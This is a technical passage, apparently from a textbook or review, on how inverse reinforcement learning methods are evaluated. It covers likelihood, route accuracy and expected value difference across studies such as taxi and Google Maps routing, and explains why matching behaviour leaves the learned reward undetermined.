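*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested its method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. Ziebart and colleagues modeled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and used features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on 20% of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start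 and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with driver's route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Local choice, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Local choice, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning searches for a reward under which the driver's route scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. Like the fastest-route rule, it gives no probabilities, so its likelihood can't be computed. The local choice model describes a soft-optimal driver who assumes that she will drive perfectly after the next turn.

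The local model and the maximum entropy model can assign different probabilities to the same routes even when they share a reward. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which start along the same road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The local model gives each of the two equally good first moves a probability of one half, so the route that doesn't share a road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. A likelihood score therefore tests the reward together with a theory of how the driver errs, and it can change with the theory even if the reward stays the same.

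The two differ by 1.06 nats, so the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's route about 2.9 times as much probability. (The paper is inconsistent about which trips this column covers. The text refers to the training set, but the table's caption refers to withheld paths.) The margins on the other scores are modest. Assuming that cab drivers take the fastest route predicts 72.4% of the distance, and IRL improves on that by about six percentage points.

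The fitted weights can also be converted into seconds. Each additional road segment, for example, is equivalent to 1.4 seconds. The experiment tested only the routes these numbers imply, not whether they describe what cab drivers dislike. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study of the same drivers by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), extended the tests to other predictions of behaviour, namely the next turn at an intersection and the destination of a half-finished trip.

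### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application was evaluated the same way. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned rewards for a worldwide road network with about 200 million states from around 110 million recorded trips. They tested on about 10 million other trips from the same two weeks, separating the training and test trips by date.

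Their main score is accuracy, the share of trips in which the highest-reward route exactly matches the one the traveller took. They also report NLL for models that provide probabilities, and the overlap between routes, which is the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives some of their results for driving in nine metropolitan areas. "Local choice" and "maximum entropy" use the driver models from the taxi study.

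| Method | Form of the reward | NLL | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | travel time only | none | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Local choice | linear in road features | 3.93 | 45.2% | 69.5% |
| Local choice | one parameter per segment | 26.84 | 49.0% | 70.8% |
| Maximum entropy | linear in road features | 4.44 | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Maximum entropy | one parameter per segment | 26.75 | 49.2% | 70.9% |
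| Barnes and colleagues' own | neural network plus one parameter per segment | 2.88 | 50.3% | 70.9% |

Giving every road segment its own parameter made the best guess right more often but made the likelihood much worse, with either model of the driver. The richer local-choice model was worse by 22.9 nats, which means it gave the traveller's route a probability billions of times smaller on average. Barnes and colleagues don't explain the gap. It looks a lot like the result for the "large" reward, which produces the right guess with far too much confidence, but the table alone can't establish that overconfidence is the cause.

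Accuracy is the sensible score for a navigation service, because the service shows the user only the best route, and that route stays the same if every cost is multiplied by ten. Forecasting traffic, or predicting whether a driver will take a particular road, depends on the model's probabilities, so the model with an NLL of 26.84 would be a bad choice.

Barnes and colleagues' own method applies a noisy model of the driver to the next H steps and a perfect planner beyond that. Setting H to 1 gives the local choice model, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL. Accuracy was highest at H = 10, by a fraction of a percentage point, and they suggest that people may weigh all the routes within some distance and approximate the rest. The share of exact matches was 49.6% with the final worldwide model, up from 42.8% with travel time plus hand-tuned penalties.

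An example from Nottingham shows how a reward can predict well without describing a preference. The map data marked a useful road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned costs sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned model put a large positive reward on the gated segment, which cancelled the error and predicted the drivers' route. Drivers presumably don't prefer roads with gates, so if someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the model would favour that road for no reason.

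Held-out trips from the same region would never expose this, because the training and test data share the map error. Applying the model to another region is a harder test. When Barnes and colleagues applied the Barcelona model in Syracuse, accuracy dropped by 9.1%, though it barely fell for some other pairs of regions. They also accept that their policy will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

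### Small errors over a long task

A policy can predict single steps well and still earn a poor return. Suppose a learned policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step of the expert's trajectory. Its NLL is only 0.01 nats per step, but over 100 steps this adds up to one nat, and the chance that the policy completes the task matching the expert at every step is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

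The reward lost to a departure depends on what happens afterwards. The learner loses about one step's reward over the whole task if it can recover at once, but 37 steps' worth on average if a departure ruins everything that follows. In a ten-step task, the latter loss is half a step's worth, so making the task ten times longer makes the loss about seventy times larger. In general, the shortfall in return can grow with the square of the task's length, which Barnes and colleagues cite as a weakness of behavioural cloning.

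The held-out demonstrations can't show which case applies, because they include only states that the expert visited, and the damage happens in states that the expert avoided. Two policies can have identical NLLs even if only one of them recovers from its mistakes. A learned reward helps to the extent that a planner can use it to work out a recovery, but its values in the unvisited states are guesses.

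### Choosing a learner without the true reward

Prediction is the natural score when the experts are people. In simulated control tasks, experimenters can score by return instead. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) observe in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that researchers commonly also use the true return to choose an algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. This isn't possible in a real imitation problem, because the true return isn't available, and there would be little need for imitation if it were.

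They therefore tested selecting settings by measures that don't need the true reward. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four in manipulation with a robot hand. They used three algorithms: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method in the style of GAIL, and a method that minimises a distance between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions. For each algorithm and task, they repeatedly drew 25 of 100 settings at random, picked the best setting by each measure, and looked up its true return.

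The best measure was the distance between the states the agent visited and those in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings produced policies whose return was, on average, about the same as the expert's. Action error, the squared difference between the agent's and expert's actions in the expert's states, did worse. In some cases, selecting by action error still produced policies with at least 75% of the expert's return. Hussenot and colleagues expected action error to be weak because it ignores the system's dynamics, and so doesn't reflect where a wrong action leads. It also tended to favour behavioural cloning, which trains on that same error.

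Using held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference. That goes against the usual advice, but the held-out sets contained only five trajectories, and most of the algorithms weren't directly minimising the measure used for selection.

The return under the learned reward was a poor guide for choosing settings, usually worse than action error. In the adversarial method, the reward keeps changing during training, so scores from different runs may be on different scales. On the robot-hand tasks, all three algorithms looked much better when settings were chosen by true return than by any substitute. Published results that used the true return to choose settings may therefore overstate how well these methods work for someone who doesn't have it.

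### Separate guarantees for behaviour and reward

Comparing visited states or whole trajectories avoids much of the problem with one-step scores, and theory has moved in that direction too. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. The divergence is the expected NLL of a full trajectory minus the part due to the expert's own noise. In the two-action example, it is 0.109 nats for "small" and 2.11 for "large". If it is close to zero, then under any bounded reward the learner's return must be close to the expert's.

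Given unlimited data, maximising likelihood has the same solution as the adversarial formulation of IRL, which trains a policy and a reward against each other. With deterministic transitions, this also holds for a finite set of demonstrations. With random transitions, chance outcomes in the demonstrated trajectories add a term to the likelihood objective, and maximising it can become much harder computationally.

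For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they then prove two bounds for the adversarial formulation. With n demonstrations,

excess KL divergence ≲ d*/(τn)  and  ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H ≲ d*/n,

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes faster. θ̂ is the learned weight vector and θ* is the best one in the class. The quantity d* is an effective number of features, equal to τd when the transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the expert exactly. Earlier bounds shrank with the square root of n, so a hundred times more demonstrations bought a tenfold improvement. Here they buy a hundredfold one. The results are purely theoretical, with no experiments.

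This paper is unusual in IRL because it gives a guarantee for the reward weights. The subscript H in its error measure stands for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian weights an error in the reward by how much that error changes the distribution of trajectories, so an error that leaves the distribution unchanged gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the features in the two-action example are "took a" and "reached X". They always occur together in the source environment, so moving reward from one to the other does not change behaviour there. The true reward has weights (0, 1) and the action-based reward has weights (1, 0), but their distance in the Hessian norm is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule out such cases by assuming that every direction in the weights affects behaviour, and note that without this assumption their analysis holds only up to weight differences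 that do not affect behaviour. Within those limits, the reward error and the KL divergence between the fitted model and the best one are equivalent up to constants.

The reward in the class that best predicts the expert's behavior may not be her actual reward. If no reward in the class fits her exactly, θ* is the weight vector that predicts her best, and more demonstrations bring the learner closer to θ*. A rich enough class always contains a perfect predictor, because using the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward reproduces that policy.

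### When the best predictor has the wrong horizon

With few demonstrations, overfitting can make even a correct assumption unhelpful. IRL algorithms usually take the expert's discount factor as given. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) asked whether a lower discount factor, which reduces the weight of distant rewards in planning, might give better results.

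They bound the loss in true value by a sum of two errors. Write γ₀ for the true discount factor, γ for the one in the learner's model, and |Π_γ| for the number of different policies that can be optimal at γ. The error from estimating the reward with N demonstrated state-action pairs grows roughly as

√(log|Π_γ| / N) / (1 − γ)²

and the error from planning with the wrong discount factor is proportional to (γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)). Raising γ towards γ₀ removes the planning error, but it also increases the number of policies that the learner could fit to the same few examples. Somewhere below γ₀ there may be a better compromise.

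They used cross-validation to choose the discount factor, with 80% of the expert's state-action pairs in a training set and 20% in a validation set. They drew 20 discount factors at random below the true value of 0.99, learned a reward for each, and kept the reward and discount factor whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest validation states. They tested this with linear-programming IRL and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid task, using ten environments of each.

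The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both algorithms, on all four tasks and at every amount of data. The discount factor chosen by cross-validation produced fewer wrong actions than the true one, and did almost as well as an unrealistic benchmark that used all the demonstrations for training and every state for testing.

With plentiful data, linear-programming IRL made few errors even at very low discount factors. A planner that barely looks ahead can still copy the expert if the reward indicates the right action in each state. Enough demonstrations show which action that is, so the learned reward works like the action-based reward on a larger scale.

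Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu propose learning the reward and the horizon together as the more natural form of the problem, and their results support this approach for predicting actions. But they had set the expert's discount factor themselves, so they knew that the models selected by validation score were wrong about how far ahead the expert looks. A reward learned this way explains the expert's choices only when paired with the shorter horizon, and a planner that used it with the true discount factor could choose differently from the expert.

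## Expected value difference, which judges a reward by the policy it produces

A reward learned for one planning horizon can mislead a planner that uses another. The direct way to find out what a learned reward leads to is to optimise it and see how the resulting policy performs. Expected value difference (EVD) is a common score for this. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, computed it in three steps:

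1. Hold the learned reward fixed and find the deterministic policy that is optimal for it.
2. Measure that policy's return under the true reward.
3. Subtract this from the highest return that any policy can earn under the true reward.

In symbols,

EVD(r̂) = max over π of J(π) − J(π_r̂)

where r̂ is the learned reward, π_r̂ is its optimal policy and J is the return under the true reward. A score of 0 means that someone who optimises the learned reward loses nothing by the standard of the true one. EVD can't be negative, because no policy beats the optimum.

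A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Levine and colleagues could have used the soft-optimal policy instead, since they drew many of their demonstrations from one. But they were comparing methods that assume a soft-optimal expert with margin-based methods, such as maximum margin planning, that don't model the expert's noise this way. They thought it unfair to score the margin-based methods as if they did.

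The running example shows how much this choice can matter. The soft policies in the table have temperature 1, and the last column repeats the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of new demonstrations.

| Candidate | EVD | EVD with soft policy | Expected NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| Large | 0 | below 0.001 | 2.69 |
| Small | 0 | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0.502 | 0.695 |
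| Action-based | 0 | 0.269 | 0.582 |

A deterministic planner chooses a under four of the five candidates, for a loss of 0, and b under "reversed", for a loss of 1. With soft policies, each loss is 1 minus the return reported earlier, so "small" again scores almost the same as "reversed", and even the true reward has a loss of 0.269.

The EVD and likelihood rankings differ most on "large", which has the worst likelihood of the five but an EVD of 0, the best possible score. "Small" and "reversed" have nearly the same likelihood but are at opposite ends of the EVD scale. Likelihood heavily penalises an exaggerated preference, whereas EVD penalises only a reversed one. Neither score distinguishes the action-based reward from the true one.

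### Variants of the score

Arora and Doshi recommend a close relative of EVD, the inverse learning error (ILE), which they reach by elimination. They reject the distance between the learned and true rewards because rescaling a reward leaves its optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Comparing the two policies directly doesn't satisfy them either, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. They therefore compare values:

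ILE = ‖V^E − V^r̂‖

Here V^E is the list of true returns from each state under the expert's policy, and V^r̂ is the same list for the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The bars denote a norm, which reduces the differences between the two lists to one number.

Unlike EVD, ILE takes the expert as its reference point, which matters if the expert is noisy. In the two-action example, the expert earns 0.731 and "always a" earns 1, so even the true reward has an ILE of 0.269 in the start state. Using soft policies on both sides would reduce the true reward's ILE to zero, but "large" would then score 0.269 and "reversed" 0.234. "Large" has the right preference but would rank below "reversed", which has the wrong one, because the policy from "large" does better than the expert.

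This happens because the norm discards the sign of the difference. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) also takes an absolute difference, but it compares with the optimal policy, so the sign never changes and the absolute value has no effect.

ILE, as used in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021), also sums the differences over every state, so it tests the policy even in states the policy would never reach from the usual start states. EVD depends on the distribution of start states, so a wide distribution gives it some of the same coverage.

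Expected value differences (EVDs) summed over many states are hard to compare between papers. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) reports EVDs from 11.3 to 48.9 for four methods on a small grid with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Under those settings, the values of two policies from any single state can differ by at most 20, so 48.9 must combine several states.

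It helps to normalise EVD by dividing it by the gap in value between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. In the running example, "Reversed" scores 2, which means the policy it produces does worse than random.

Bayesian methods complicate the procedure because they return a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. Mandyam and colleagues draw rewards from the posterior and compute the EVD of each. Averaging those scores gives a different answer from scoring the average reward. If the posterior gave equal probability to "true" and "reversed", the sampled rewards would have an average EVD of 0.5. The average reward for reaching X would be 0.495, which still favours a, so its EVD would be 0. An EVD of 0 hides the uncertainty about the expert's preference that the average of 0.5 reflects.

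Like return, EVD requires the true reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the posterior over rewards instead. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the method computes how far a fixed policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of these shortfalls, called the value at risk. At the 95th percentile, for example, the posterior probability of a larger shortfall is only 5%. The method also corrects for the limited number of samples.

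These shortfalls are in the units of each sampled reward. The policy "always b" falls short by 10 under "large", 1 under "true" and 0.01 under "small", so a few samples with large reward values could dominate the result. Dividing each shortfall by the gap between the optimal policy and a random one makes all three equal to 2. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same percentile method to these normalised differences. The bound's accuracy depends on the posterior's, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the learner's model of the expert is wrong.

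### One policy stands in for the whole reward

EVD is a hybrid of the two criteria. It takes a reward as input, as a test of reward recovery should, but the reward affects the score only through its optimal policy. Two rewards with the same optimal policy therefore have the same EVD, however different they are otherwise.

Multiplying a reward by any positive number therefore leaves its EVD unchanged, as "large" and "small" show. So does potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of a state function to the reward and never changes the optimal policy. Errors in the reward for outcomes that the chosen policy avoids also don't affect EVD, unless they are large enough to change which policy is chosen.

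Suppose the two-action problem had a third action, c, leading to a state Z with a true reward of −100. A learned reward that correctly assigned 1 to X but assigned 0.99 to Z would be wrong about Z by almost 101. A planner would still choose a, so the EVD would be 0. If the learned value of Z rose to 1.01, the planner would choose c and the EVD would jump to 101. A learned reward can therefore have an EVD of 0 even when a small additional estimation error would lead to a disastrous policy, and the EVD doesn't show how small that error would need to be.

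Some papers treat a low score as evidence of an accurate reward. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* describes ILE as "inversely proportional to the accuracy of the learned reward function". Mandyam and colleagues write that a lower EVD implies that the posterior is more concentrated at the true reward weights. The running example contradicts both claims, because the action-based reward scores as well as the true reward even though it gives no value to reaching X.

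One of Mandyam and colleagues' experiments shows the same gap. On a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in one corner, the average of their posterior was highest in the correct corner, so a planner using it would go there. But the average was wrong in other states. They noticed these errors because they plotted the rewards as well as computing EVD.

Ju deliberately used this looseness. He drew reward weights from a learned distribution and kept those that had a low EVD but differed from one another by more than a set amount. The resulting rewards had visibly different patterns and EVDs of about 10.2. Ju presents them as alternative solutions to the same IRL problem, which is reasonable if the aim is a good policy, but if the aim is to find out what the expert wanted, they are competing answers, and EVD can't be used to choose between them.

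Recovering the exact reward may not matter if the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, when the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, certain wrong rewards give exactly the same differences in value between policies as the true reward. Behavioural cloning can produce such a reward. Exact recovery becomes necessary when the dynamics or discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the loss in return in the target environment separately from the error in the learned reward in the source environment. Its measure of return includes a temperature, so it compares soft policies rather than deterministic ones.

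### Ties and near-ties

The procedure assumes that the learned reward has one optimal policy. Under a constant reward every policy is optimal, so the score depends on how the planner breaks ties. In the two-action example, a planner that takes the first action on its list gets an EVD of 0 if the list begins with a and 1 if it begins with b. A planner that picks at random gets 0.5 on average. GAIL's final discriminator rewards both actions equally, so its EVD would be just as arbitrary, even though the policy trained with it copies the expert perfectly.

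*Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that a reward can be unsafe to optimise even when the expert's policy is optimal under it. Other policies may also be optimal under that reward, and there is no limit on how badly they can do under the true reward.

Near-ties cause the same problem when the planner is imperfect. Every policy comes within 0.01 of the optimum under "small", so a learning algorithm that stops at that tolerance could return "always b". The EVD of 0 in the table assumes an exact planner. In large problems, experimenters optimise the reward with approximate reinforcement learning, so EVD depends partly on how well that optimiser works.

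*Reward Compatibility* gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this. If every nearly optimal policy for the learned reward visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, then all of these policies will do well under the true reward. This condition is stronger than an EVD of 0, which concerns only the policy the planner happened to return. An experimenter could test something closer to it by reporting the worst EVD among all policies within some tolerance of the optimum.

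### The objectworld experiment

Levine and colleagues computed EVD in new environments as well as the original one to test whether their learned rewards had the right structure. Their main test was "objectworld", a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction.

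The true reward depends on only two of the outer colours:

| Position | True reward |
|---|---|
| Within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2 | positive |
| Within 3 cells of outer colour 1 only | negative |
| Anywhere else | zero |

The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The learner gets the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as a number or as a set of binary features such as "closer than 5 cells". This makes 4 numerical or 128 binary features with two colours, and 24 or 768 with twelve.

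A weighted sum of these features can't represent the true reward. Being near colour 1 is bad and being near colour 2 alone is neutral, so a sum would make being near both bad, but being near both is the only thing the expert wants. Levine and colleagues' own method, Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL), can represent such combinations because it models the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the features. It also learns how relevant each feature is.

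They compared it with maximum entropy IRL, which used a weighted sum of the supplied features, and with FIRL, an earlier method of theirs that constructs new features from the supplied ones but assumes an optimal expert. The demonstrations were eight-step paths from a soft-optimal expert. One set of tests used two colours and varied the number of paths from 4 to 128. Another used 32 paths and varied the number of colours from 2 to 12.

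Levine and colleagues then used each learned reward to plan in the original grid and in four additional random grids, labelled "transfer", with the objects in new positions. They repeated every test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, and it kept performing well as they added distractors. The other two methods improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than GPIRL.

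Maximum entropy IRL failed because it couldn't express the combination of colours, and it did even worse with numerical distances than with binary features. FIRL failed because it learned an overly complicated reward under which the noisy expert would have been optimal, so it treated the expert's mistakes as preferences.

A second experiment, on a simulated three-lane highway, shows a clearer difference between results in the original environment and in new ones. The expert drove as fast as possible but avoided exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With binary features, GPIRL did only slightly better than the other methods on the original highway, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues concluded that the other methods had learned reasonable rewards for the original highway in terms of the wrong features, an error that their low EVD on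 that highway did not reveal.

The results were similar when people drove the simulated car, although the "true reward" in that test was the driving rule that Levine and colleagues had set. They acknowledge choosing tasks that are hard for methods based on weighted sums of features. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features.

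*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) later used the same pair of tests, reporting EVD in the training world and in a new one without demonstrations. "Transfer" in these experiments means a new layout with the same rules of movement. The transfer test shows whether a reward uses the right features, but a reward that passes could still produce a poor policy if the dynamics changed.

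### When a good training score misleads

Even a new layout can reverse the ranking of two learned rewards. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines the measures that human-robot interaction researchers use to evaluate learned rewards. One common measure, absolute regret, is EVD for a single planned trajectory. It is the user's reward for the best trajectory minus the user's reward for the one the robot chose.

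The first example is a vehicle that moves at constant speed along smooth curves and can choose how tightly to turn. The user dislikes long paths and jerky motion equally, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Estimate A puts 0.4 on path length and 0.6 on jerk, and estimate B swaps these weights. The vehicle plans a path to one goal in a training task and to a different goal in a test task.

| Estimate | Regret in training | Regret in test |
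|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.52 | 0 |

A researcher who chose by training score would pick A, which does worse in the test. The two tasks have the same dynamics and features and differ only in where the goal is. Comparing the weights directly would not have helped, because both estimates are equally far from the user's weights.

The reversal happens because the return doesn't change smoothly with the learned weights. A robot going round an obstacle may take the same path for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side when one weight passes a threshold. These thresholds differ between tasks, so an error in the weights that is harmless in one task can greatly reduce the return in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that, in the worst case, an estimate can earn nearly all the available reward in training and still have no useful guarantee in some test environment.

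To see how often this happens in less contrived cases, they simulated three planning problems: the same kind of vehicle moving near people, a car on a road, and a robot arm serving drinks. For each problem, they drew 100 random sets of weights and treated some as users' weights and all 100 as possible estimates. An estimate's relative reward is the share of the best achievable reward that it earned. They measured how well this relative reward in a training task predicted the estimate's relative reward in test tasks, and repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds.

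| Planning problem | Mean linear correlation | Mean rank correlation | Lowest linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle near people | 0.44 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| Car on a road | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.57 |
| Arm serving drinks | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.21 |

A correlation of 1 would make the training score a perfect guide to the test score, and a negative one means that estimates with better training scores tended to do worse in the test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the correlations weak for both the vehicle and the car. That is too harsh for the car if the purpose is to rank methods, since a rank correlation of 0.76 means that the training order usually carries over fairly well to the test. The variation between users and tasks is more worrying, because a researcher with one training task can't tell whether the training score is a good guide in that case.

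The experiment used random weights instead of learned ones. Many of these are estimates that a competent algorithm would never produce, so the correlations don't show how often the problem affects published comparisons. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they haven't studied this, and that their planning problems are relatively simple.

They suggest testing each learned reward in several environments, possibly including some chosen to make it fail. Levine and colleagues did the first part of this by using four extra grids. Random layouts give a fair estimate of average performance on similar layouts, but they can easily miss the rare one in which a small error in the reward changes the plan completely.

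## Why matching the behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

The action-based reward scored the same as the true one on return, likelihood and EVD. More demonstrations would not have distinguished them, because many rewards explain the expert's policy equally well even when that policy is known exactly in every state. Some of these rewards restate the true reward in a harmless way, but others predict different behaviour when the environment changes.

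### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Their basic case has finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the expert takes action 1 everywhere. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

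(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out.

The expert's long-run values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals V and the condition simplifies to P₁V ≥ PₐV. This means that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the Bellman optimality condition, by which a policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it.

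If every state has the same reward c, then every state has the value c/(1 − γ). Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, so P₁V and PₐV are equal and the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0. A constant reward therefore makes every policy optimal.

The inequalities are also linear in R. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. For the policy "always a" in the two-action example, the condition only requires the reward for X to be at least as high as the reward for Y. Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible, which a linear program can find. This usually excludes the constant reward, but they called it a heuristic. The preference for wide separation comes from the analyst, not the demonstrations.

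A noisy expert's behaviour rules out some rewards, but many others still fit it. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward cannot explain every soft-optimal policy. In the two-action example, a constant reward would lead the expert to choose each action half the time, but the expert chooses action a 73.1% of the time.

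### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave the resulting behaviour the same. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Three kinds of change matter most here.

**Positive scaling** multiplies the reward by a number c > 0. This multiplies every policy's return by c, so the same policies remain optimal. But a soft-optimal policy does change, as in the earlier example of "large" and "small".

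**Potential shaping**, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, picks any function Φ of the state and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the added shaping terms are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, which cancel to −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so optimal policies stay the same. Soft-optimal policies also stay the same, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s). In a maze, for example, Φ could measure closeness to the exit, so the agent gets a bonus for approaching the exit and loses it if it retreats.

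Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case Φ = −c/(1 − γ). (If an agent can end the episode early, paying it c per step is no longer neutral, because a longer episode collects more. Shaping avoids this by requiring Φ to be zero in terminal states.)

**Taking the expectation over the next state** replaces the reward with

r(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over next states. Return is already an expectation over next states, so averaging the reward first makes no difference to any policy's return. In the two-action example, a always leads to X, so the expected true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b. That is exactly the action-based reward.

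More generally, any two rewards with the same expectation for each state and action are interchangeable. Skalse and colleagues call changing one into the other S′-redistribution. Suppose action a reached X only 80% of the time and Y otherwise, and the true reward was 1 for X and 0 for Y. The true reward would then average 0.8 for a. A reward of 0.5 for reaching X by a and 2 for reaching Y by a would have the same average, although it is higher for failure than for success. If a's success rate fell to 50%, the true reward would average 0.5 and the other one 1.25.

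| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies | Same soft-optimal policy | Still harmless under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | yes | no, unless the temperature scales too | yes |
| Potential shaping | yes | yes | yes, with the same discount factor |
| Expectation over the next state | yes | yes | no |

The shaping terms cancel only if the planner uses the same discount factor γ as the shaping terms. With a different discount factor γ′, the agent is left with an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for reaching s′, which can change its behaviour.

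Redistribution is far more dangerous. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, the true reward can be redistributed to have any expected value in the new environment. The old and new probabilities each put one condition on the rewards for the possible next states. Because the two distributions differ, these conditions are independent, so some set of rewards satisfies both. This requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change them, although a related ambiguity remains.

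### A reward made out of the policy

The gap between behaviour and reward is easiest to see in a reward that anyone can write down without doing any inverse reinforcement learning. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and set

r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

At temperature 1, the soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself. To prove it, suppose that the soft value V is zero in every state. Then

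1. the long-run value of an action is Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) = log π(a|s);
2. the soft value is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as supposed;
3. the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = π(a|s).

With the reward log π(a|s) at temperature 1, V = 0 is the only solution to the soft Bellman equation when γ is below 1. At another temperature τ, the reward τ log π(a|s) likewise makes π the soft-optimal policy.

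The transition probabilities enter only in the first step, where they multiply zero, so the result holds under any dynamics. If someone moves the goal, reverses the conveyor belt or rewires the controls, re-optimising this reward at the same temperature produces the old policy again. The reward gives new demonstrations as high a likelihood as any model can, but taking its exponential gives back the policy, so it contains the same information as the cloned policy.

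For the two-action expert, log π is −0.313 for a and −1.313 for b. Adding 1.313 to both gives the action-based reward, which is 1 for a and 0 for b. The action-based reward is therefore the log of the cloned policy plus a constant.

A log-policy reward also gets a perfect EVD in the source environment, which is more surprising. If the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1 for a true reward R with soft value V, then

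log π(a|s) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

The right-hand side is the true reward after shaping with Φ = V and averaging over the next state. Neither change affects which policies are optimal under the source dynamics. A deterministic planner that optimises log π in the source environment will therefore find a policy that is optimal for the true reward, and may do better than the noisy expert. EVD, like return and likelihood, thus does not show that log π depends on the source environment's transition probabilities.

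### What a complete policy does determine

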